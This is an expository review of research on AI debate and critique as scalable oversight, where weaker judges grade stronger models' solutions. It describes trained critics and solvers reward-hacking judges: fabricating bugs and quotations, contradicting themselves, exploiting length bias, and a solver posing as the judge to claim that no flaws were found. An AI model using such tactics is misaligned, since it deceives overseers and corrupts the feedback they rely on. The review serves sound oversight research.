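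Most solutions were correct, so a judge could look good by approving everything. A judge who approved every solution by Opus 4.6 would be right about 61% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure, macro-F1. For "incorrect" verdicts, let *P* be the share that are justified and *R* the share of incorrect solutions that the judge catches. Then

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

which is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for "correct" verdicts. The judge who approves everything scores 0.76 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

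| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 |

The first three judges gained 14 to 16 points, and the changes for the other two could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong grid in 18.3% of all puzzles after consultancy and in 8.3% after debate, and it hardly ever rejected a correct one in either format.

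In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same team, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, even if they are guessing. The team replied that this explains about one of the 14 points for the larger Qwen pair. They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions approved and the share of incorrect ones rejected, which is 50% for any judge that guesses. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in the same three pairs, and plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points.

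Part of the Qwen gain came from instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace the code for itself. When the researchers removed these and similar warnings, the score rose to 0.774 after consultancy and, by a smaller amount, to 0.847 after debate, so debate's gain over consultancy halved to 7.3 points. The warnings had apparently led this judge to overrule correct solutions when no critic was present.

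### A better critic or a more careful judge

Elasky and colleagues argue that for debate to help, the critic must be better at classifying solutions than the judge is when shown only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the next table, the critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong decisions. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

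| Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 from the solution alone | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

When the last two judges saw only the critic's opening statement, their rates of checking fell further, to 16% and 25%. Claude Opus produced these figures by reading the judges' reasoning and marking whether each verdict rested on the judge's own derivation or trace. For code, it read a sample of 51 to 89 correct verdicts for each judge and format. A fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error, but nobody compared Opus's labels with a person's.

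The critic's advantage over the judge could explain the results on its own, however the judge behaved. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was no better than its judge, so neither judge had much to gain. In the three successful pairs, the judge scored about the same as the critic, as would also be expected if it had copied the critic's decisions.

In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* described the judges as probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify. Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (a measure of how often it classifies solutions correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This was the largest drop among the three judges compared, although by the other measure Qwen3.5-35B checked nearly everything. A judge can evidently write out a check and still reach the critic's conclusion. Copying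 can't explain the whole drop, though, because problems the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge.

Five pairs are too few to separate the two conditions. Even if the critic's advantage were unrelated to success, the two failures would be the two pairs with the smallest advantage one time in ten. The successful pairs also contain the most capable models.

Two further tests each changed one thing. The first replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which was as capable as the critic. Debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, which supports the condition about the critic's advantage. The second test removed the warnings, including an instruction to trace the code before every verdict, and judgments of debates did not get worse. This is only weak evidence against the condition about verification, because nobody measured how often the judge checked without that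 instruction.

In June the team added three pairs on mathematics, and gpt-oss-20B, which had gained nothing on code, improved from 0.682 after consultancy to 0.746 after debate. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so the critic made up for the harm done by the proposer's speeches but gave the judge no advantage over reading the solution alone.

### A judge that checks and a judge that restates

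In one puzzle, Opus 4.6 had to turn a 10-by-10 grid into a 20-by-20 grid. In the worked examples, the small grid reappears unchanged somewhere inside the large one. The proposer put copies of it in the top left and bottom right corners. The critic objected to the second copy because an example of the same size had nothing like it. It then dropped the objection and said it agreed, because another example did have the small grid at the bottom right and because it could not say what should be there instead.

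The judge, Opus 4.5, checked the examples and found the small grid at the top left in one and at the bottom right in another, but never in both places at once. It correctly rejected the solution with 70% confidence, as 165 of the 400 cells were wrong. In consultancy, the same model had approved this grid after comparing it with the proposer's own description of the pattern. The critic's reason for dropping the objection was bad, because the small grid can appear in either place without being able to appear in both at once. A judge that only repeated the critic's conclusion would have missed the conflict between the solution and the examples.

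The gpt-oss judge had to assess a proposer's program meant to compute how many grid points one must block so that no path of horizontal and vertical steps leads out of a disc of radius *n*. The sample answers are 4, 8 and 16 for radii 1, 2 and 3. The program rounds the radius up to a power of two and multiplies by 4. This fits the samples, but it gives 16 for radius 4, and the correct answer is 20.

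The critic rejected the program for a made-up reason, claiming that it multiplies the radius itself by 4 and so fails on the third sample. Yet the critic endorsed the proposer's formula as the correct answer to the problem. The judge correctly dismissed the objection because it described a different program. The judge then made a table comparing the program's output with the expected output. For radius 10, which is not among the samples, it took the expected output from the proposer's formula and wrote 64, but the correct figure is 56. The judge had compared the formula with itself, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

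The full transcript of this debate shows that the program has a special rule for radius 0. According to the paper's summary, the program has no such rule, and the judge was wrong to ignore radius 0, a correct counterexample. This mistake in the summary is a reason to treat the rates of checking with some caution, since they also depend on a model's reading of transcripts.

### Objections to correct solutions

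Elasky and colleagues count every rejection of a correct solution by a critic as a fabricated objection. These made up 0.8% to 1.7% of the critics' decisions on puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. The figures look reassuring partly because the critics agreed with most solutions. The same counts give a less favourable picture of the objections that they did raise:

| Critic | Correct solutions it rejected | Share of its objections that were fabricated | Wrong solutions it approved |
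|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | 3% | 8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 4% | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 16% | 33% | 37% |

A judge that accepted every objection from the smallest critic would be wrong about a third of the time. The share of fabricated objections is higher than that, because a critic that rejects a wrong solution for an invented reason still counts as right, as in the problem about the disc.

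A false objection is easier to construct for code than for a puzzle. An invented rule for a puzzle has to fit several examples that the judge can see, while an invented bug needs only one error in a long trace of the program. A judge who does not run the program may not notice the error. In one case, the critic left a line out of its trace that lowers a counter at the end of each step, and concluded that the program would print −1 where the correct output was 3. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace.

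Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake on a puzzle. As the critic, it worked out one row of the answer correctly, but misread the same row in the proposer's grid, reporting a 7 where the proposer had written a 6. It then called 7 an illegal colour, and did not correct itself even after the proposer quoted the row again. Both objections are fabricated contradictions between a solution and what it should be, and a program could have exposed either one by running the code or comparing two rows.

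Judges can also invent bugs that no critic raised. In another debate, both debaters correctly said that a program was right, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, checked it for itself, as instructed, and overruled them. It claimed that the program would overwrite the last item of a list, although the previous line prevents this. It also gave two different accounts of what the program would print, both wrong.

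Some apparent errors come from mistakes in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues gave up on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, because a review by language models found problems in 57% of them. In one task, the program must return a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. A correct program returns ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepts only nine. Under this test, a judge who approves the correct program is marked wrong, and a critic who rejects it is credited with finding a real flaw.

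### Why further speeches changed little

Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did about as well as judges who read the whole debate. In the three successful pairs, the verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases. The later speeches changed many verdicts only for the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They switched 104 from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but did not make it more accurate overall.

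This seems to conflict with the debates about stories, where some judges went wrong because they stopped after one round. In those debates the opening statements could not respond to each other, but here the critic has already read the solution, so its opening statement serves as a rebuttal. The critics also agreed with the proposer in 68% to 82% of debates, so there was nothing to rebut in those.

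The ban on changing sides may have made the speeches less useful. In one debate, the task was to build a tree of *n* points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number. With three points the sum is at least 5, but the program also accepted 3 and 4. The critic had approved the program. While preparing its first speech, it realised that the lower limit was wrong, then recalled that its instructions forbade it to change its position, and told the judge that the limits were fine. The proposer, who seems to have seen this reasoning, asked the judge to disregard "hypothetical boundary inputs". The judge tried three points with a sum of 3 anyway, saw the program fail and rejected it. If the critic had been allowed to change its position, it would have given the judge the counterexample.

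Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a single independent critique for labelling solutions. For most pairs, this cost between a quarter and a half as much as a full debate. They leave open whether longer debates are worth their cost in training. Their result also provides little evidence about debates in which one side must oppose the other. The researcher who objected to macro-F1 called the format a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the team accepted that it is not adversarial.

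### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

On the puzzles, the proposer's speeches helped the judge, Opus 4.5, to recognise correct solutions but also made wrong ones more convincing. When it saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all solutions and wrongly approved 16.0%. After consultancy, it wrongly rejected 2.5% and wrongly approved 27.7%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* by having fourteen models judge the same answers with and without an explanation. The questions were about medical images, charts and other pictures. The models could see the pictures, so they had the evidence they needed to reject a wrong answer.

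| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques. The judges approved more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. In signal detection terms, they lowered their standard for approving an answer, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. An explanation without specific content did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to the explanations' content.

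The effect also appeared on easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves 93% of the time. On these, a persuasive explanation lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Instructions to be conservative, or to solve the problem before judging, helped on average, but results under the same instruction ranged from a gain of 23 points for one judge to a small loss for another. Cai and colleagues distinguish the effect from sycophancy, in which a model gives way to pressure from a user; these judges were under no such pressure.

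They tested only explanations in favour of an answer. If a plausible objection has the opposite effect and makes judges less willing to accept an answer, a critic would make them reject more wrong answers and more correct ones, whether or not it had found an error.

Even irrelevant text can raise the grade a model gives. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to mathematical solutions that contained deliberate errors. Fourteen models then graded the solutions from 0 to 5. One sentence claimed that the method reflected reasoning the grader had "consistently supported" in the past. Appeals of this kind raised the average score in 22 of 24 comparisons, by up to 8%, while pleas for sympathy usually lowered it. Telling one of the graders to ignore persuasion only partly reduced the effect, and asking it to reason step by step tended to increase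 it.

These shifts are small, and the models are now old. GPT-3.5's largest shift raised its average score from 3.88 to 4.19. The more serious problem is that it gave flawed solutions nearly four points out of five before anyone tried to persuade it, though some of those points may have been fair credit for correct steps.

### Letting the arguers resolve the dispute

If weak judges are poor at checking arguments, one can try to leave them less to check. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace debate with a procedure borrowed from human mediation. It starts when two consultants have given different answers to a question, and it runs as follows:

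1. Each consultant writes an argument for its answer.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise, step or subquestion on which the two arguments conflict.
3. Each reconsiders how likely its answer is to be right, then keeps it or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes a new argument, and the steps repeat until the consultants agree or reach a limit on the number of turns.
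5. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides.

Both consultants aim to find the right answer, so neither has a reason to fabricate a contradiction. In the invented debate about the dam, looking for the crux would probably have shown that the two sides meant different things by "held".

On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with debate. In each dispute compared, one of the two original answers was right, so the judges of debates did no better than random guessing between them.

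A formula in the paper shows where the gain can come from. Let *a* be the share of disputes in which the consultants agree on the right answer, *d* the share in which they never agree, and *q* the judge's accuracy on a dispute that remains open. If the judge accepts whatever the consultants agree on, then

accuracy ≈ *a* + *dq*.

In a debate the consultants never agree, so accuracy is *q*, the share of disputes the judge settles correctly. Suppose instead that they can agree, and that they agree on the right answer in 50% of disputes, agree on the wrong one in 20%, and stay divided in 30%. A judge who can only guess (*q* = 50%) improves from 50% to 65%. A judge with a *q* of 80% drops to 74%, because the consultants are right in only five of every seven disputes they agree on. The method therefore helps only judges whose *q* is lower than that. The example assumes that *q* stays the same,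 although the disputes left open are probably harder.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants reason reliably, and write that a dishonest one would endanger both debate and their own method, disagreement resolution. The dangers differ because a debate opponent keeps objecting until the end, while in disagreement resolution a consultant who persuades the other of a wrong answer removes the only objection. The judge then sees two capable models in agreement. Opus 4.5 overruled such an agreement in the puzzle with the duplicated grid, but a judge that behaved as the formula assumes would have approved the grid.

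## Critics trained to win the judge's vote

The untrained critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* could agree with a solution, and usually did. Training a critic with a reward for each answer the judge rejects changes its behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval, and the judge approves every answer the critic endorses. On a correct answer, an honest critic then gets 0, while a critic that fabricates an objection gets 1 if the judge believes it. The expected reward for fabricating is therefore the judge's false-alarm rate, *f*, which is higher than the reward for honesty unless *f* is zero.

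If a share *p* of the answers is wrong and the critic always objects, its average reward is *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the rate at which objections to correct answers win the judge's vote. When three answers in four are correct, a skill that raises *h* by ten percentage points adds 0.025 to the average reward, while a trick that raises *f* by the same amount adds 0.075. As the share of correct answers rises, the critic gains more from tricks that work on them.

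### Debaters trained on stories

Debaters who defend rival answers have a more balanced incentive, because both can attack. A trick that works regardless of the truth helps them equally. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model in this format. It debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories, and the only parts of the story the judge saw were those the debaters quoted. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had further trained on human verdicts.

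Training the debaters made the judge about four percentage points more accurate, but training a consultant in the same way did not help. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself.

There was little evidence that the debaters' attacks on each other affected the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as useful as two-round debates. In a sample debate about why a family is travelling, both debaters begin their second speech by claiming that the opponent's argument "is based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words, so the accusation doesn't help the judge choose between them.

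### Harsher critiques and better answers

In critique, only one side attacks. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, both to propose solutions to competition mathematics problems and to criticise them, with a separate copy in each role. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the criticism and the critic had the final turn. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or Qwen3-30B itself, and did not change during training.

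The critics learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example as incomplete or not good enough to count as a proof, whether or not it had a flaw. In the longer debates, some first said that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, and then called it incorrect in the final speech. The judge could read both speeches, so it either missed or disregarded the critic's plain self-contradiction, and it also accepted a fabricated objection.

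In the longer debates with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and less severely. Yet the proposer's accuracy on new problems kept rising. With the weak judge, it rose further than in training without a critic, though not as far as in training on the true answers.

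#### How a worse judge can still teach

Both results can be true because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. It generates eight solutions and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. A judge can reject most correct solutions and still reject wrong ones more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that five of the eight attempts are correct:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
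|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions the judge approves | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions the judge approves | 10% | 2% |
| Right verdicts | 90% | 56% |
| Average reward of the eight attempts | 0.60 | 0.195 |
| Reward of a correct solution, compared with the average | +0.30 | +0.105 |
| Reward of a wrong solution, compared with the average | −0.50 | −0.175 |

Late in training, the judge is wrong almost half the time, but a correct solution still does better than average. A correct solution's advantage over a wrong one is *h* − *f*, the same difference that determines the judge's accuracy in the simple model of debate. This advantage shrinks from 0.8 to 0.28, which weakens the training signal without reversing it. If it reached zero, training would no longer reward the proposer more for correct solutions than for wrong ones.

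The evidence for the rise in accuracy is preliminary. It comes from one run per condition, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic. With the stronger judge, which classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, the methods did about equally well.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more favourable result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic on problems like those in American mathematics competitions. Their judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems and did not change during training.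 The judge decided only whether the solver's final answer was correct.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak without a critic. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

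Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks the true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so would not know when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

#### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues track the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let *TP* and *FN* be the numbers of correct answers that the judge approves and rejects, and *TN* and *FP* the numbers of wrong answers that the judge rejects and approves. Then

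MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

If we count every rejection as an accepted objection, the coefficient's numerator is (*h* − *f*) times the number of correct answers times the number of wrong answers. The coefficient is therefore zero when *h* equals *f*, whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh. Like macro-F1, it gives a judge little credit for approving nearly everything when most answers are correct.

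The coefficient fell steadily in training without a critic and stayed stable for much longer in debate. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient. In the invented example of the eight attempts, it falls from 0.79 to 0.34, which they would call reward hacking even though the proposer still gains by being correct.

#### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete. One problem asks in how many orders a secretary could type her remaining letters after lunch, given that she has already typed letter 8 of 9. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because she may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or it may arrive later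 in the afternoon. The solver also wrote that the critic "can't find flaws", although there was no critic. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and approved the solution.

In debate, the solver did not develop this habit. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which often persuaded the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which won it a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

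A critique can be short and still decisive. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and used a boundary value that no positive numbers can reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words. The judge never found the right answer, but it confirmed the flaw and rejected the solution.

In another debate, the critic alleged a contradiction that did not exist. The problem was to find every *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and the solver correctly answered 64 and 1/4. It used the rule that the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two, and separately checked the case where the first term is zero, which it said was necessary. The critic called this an "incorrect and contradictory use" of the rule. But if the first term is zero, the three terms are 0, 1 and 2/3, which do not form a geometric sequence, so the check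 and the rule agree. The judge worked through the case and dismissed the objection. The critic missed a better, though minor, objection that *x* = 1/4 gives the terms −2, 0 and 0, and some definitions of a geometric sequence exclude zeros.

#### Word limits

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to a separate summary by Kenton and colleagues. If the judge rejects nearly everything, *h* and *f* are both close to 1, and correct solutions get hardly more reward than wrong ones.

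The instructions stated the word limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. Its private reasoning had no length limit. Training went about equally well under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably hack the judge by default unless developers restrict it. They also see a drawback, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

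#### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these fabrications. Even so, the judge's verdicts held up better with the critic than without one.

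When the solver could reply to the critique, the judge focused more on the mathematics and its verdicts became more reliable. The solver was then nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge without a rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, because its verdicts were already stable with a single critique. However, the solver also learned to argue badly in its rebuttals, using capital letters and accusing the critic.

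In a further test, they instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge accepted many of them, yet the solver improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This supports the explanation of how proposers in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could improve while the judge got worse.

### Why the two studies differ

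Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debates, in which the critic spoke last and gained only from rejections, whether or not its objections were true. Both conditions also held in the two-turn debates at Google DeepMind, where the judge stayed reliable for much longer, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

Kenton and colleagues point to how easy the problems were. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of them and correctly judge most solutions, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems could encourage lying, because a critic gains little from getting better at finding mistakes when few answers are wrong.

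But the Google DeepMind critic still hacked the judge on harder problems when it could write without a length limit. Wells and colleagues also capped speeches, at 768 tokens, which is nearly 600 words of ordinary text and about four times Google DeepMind's longest limit. Word limits may therefore explain much of the difference. Neither team tried the other's problems under its own rules, which would help settle the matter.

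The judge's quality probably matters too, since the critic at Google DeepMind bluffed most when the judge could not reason step by step. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied this without critics, by training small models on school mathematics with different judges. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%.

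Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang asked whether hacking depends on this gap in ability or only on the judge's own ability. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was hacked 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the idea that the gap determines how soon hacking happens. However, 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

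### Choosing the best of many critiques

Training a critic is expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated it by selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If *N* solutions have ranks from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest), the chance of keeping the solution with rank *r* is

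(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the chance of keeping the top solution is 18%, and the chance of keeping one of the top ten is 89%. The same method simulates a critic keeping the critique that most lowers the judge's estimate.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this drop. Selecting the most damaging critique brought almost no further gain on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

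The programming examples suggest that a critique works best when it includes an input on which the program fails. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique called the formula suspicious but found no counterexample, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique described a tree with a centre and two branches of one step each. It claimed that the walk takes 4 steps on average while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

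Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the critic's figure of 4 is wrong. The walk needs one step to reach the first end and then four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The formula does fail on this tree, and the judge was right to reject the program. But a judge who believes this figure would probably also believe an equally precise wrong figure used against a correct program.

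The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from optimising critics. Selection also cannot teach a model a trick that works across problems, whereas a solver in training can learn what a fixed critic tends to overlook. This difference may explain why ordinary critics were good enough here, while Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics that did not train along with the solver were no better than no critic.

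### Penalties, final statements and word limits

Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. The proposer would of course like to call every objection spurious, so someone else has to check. Suppose that a checker flags a fabricated objection with probability *q* and a real one, by mistake, with probability *w*, and that each flag costs the critic *c*. On average, a fabricated objection to a correct answer earns *f* − *qc*, and a real objection to a wrong answer earns *h* − *wc*. Lying loses money and honest criticism pays if

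*f*/*q* < *c* < *h*/*w*.

With *f* = 0.6, *h* = 0.9, *q* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.1, any penalty between 0.75 and 9 works. Even a fixed penalty on every objection, flagged or not, would work if it were between *f* and *h*. But training pushes *f* towards *h*, and once they are equal, a penalty works only if the checker flags fabricated objections more often than real ones.

Some systems that grade mathematical proofs already use such a checker. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) notes that a model grading flawed proofs could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the flaws. It therefore trains a second model to check whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) bases the reward on a comparison with errors marked by experts, including a check for false reports. This comparison is harder for a critic to exploit, but it requires expert annotations,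 which developers lack for the problems debate is meant to address.

Checking a particular objection may be easier than judging a whole solution. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) split the work between a model that proposes errors and one that checks each of them. The same model scored 0.68 at telling good from bad when it judged whole solutions to research-level problems and 0.90 when it judged specific alleged errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since many invented errors may be easy to dismiss.

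When Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected few valid solutions, this method left 46% fewer invalid solutions for people to review than a vote among the model's own verdicts. But they did not reward the model that proposes errors for getting them past the checker. A critic with that incentive would also look for the checker's weaknesses, and it could try many objections, because one confirmed error is enough for a rejection. If the checker has an independent 1% chance of confirming each false objection, 20 of them will get a correct solution rejected 18% of the time.

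A developer who has the true answers could reward the critic only when the judge reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed solver. The critic readily learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or the judge was too hard to persuade.

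Wells and colleagues also suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then not tailor its last speech to the proposer's final defence. But it could still agree at first and raise a new objection at the end, when the proposer could not answer. To prevent this, the judge would also have to ignore objections that first appear in a final statement. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the proposer's side spoke last, which helped the weakened judge but also let the solver make claims that nobody could answer.

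Word limits have the most direct evidence of any remedy for critics, but they restrict only length, so a critic can still make false claims. "The seventh line has a sign error" is just as short when it is false, and refuting it may take longer. A diverse jury might also correct for one judge's bias toward long critiques, if its members did not share that bias. Invented quotations are easier to deal with because the critic and the judge both have the solver's text. A program could check every quotation against that text and withhold the reward for a critique that misquotes.
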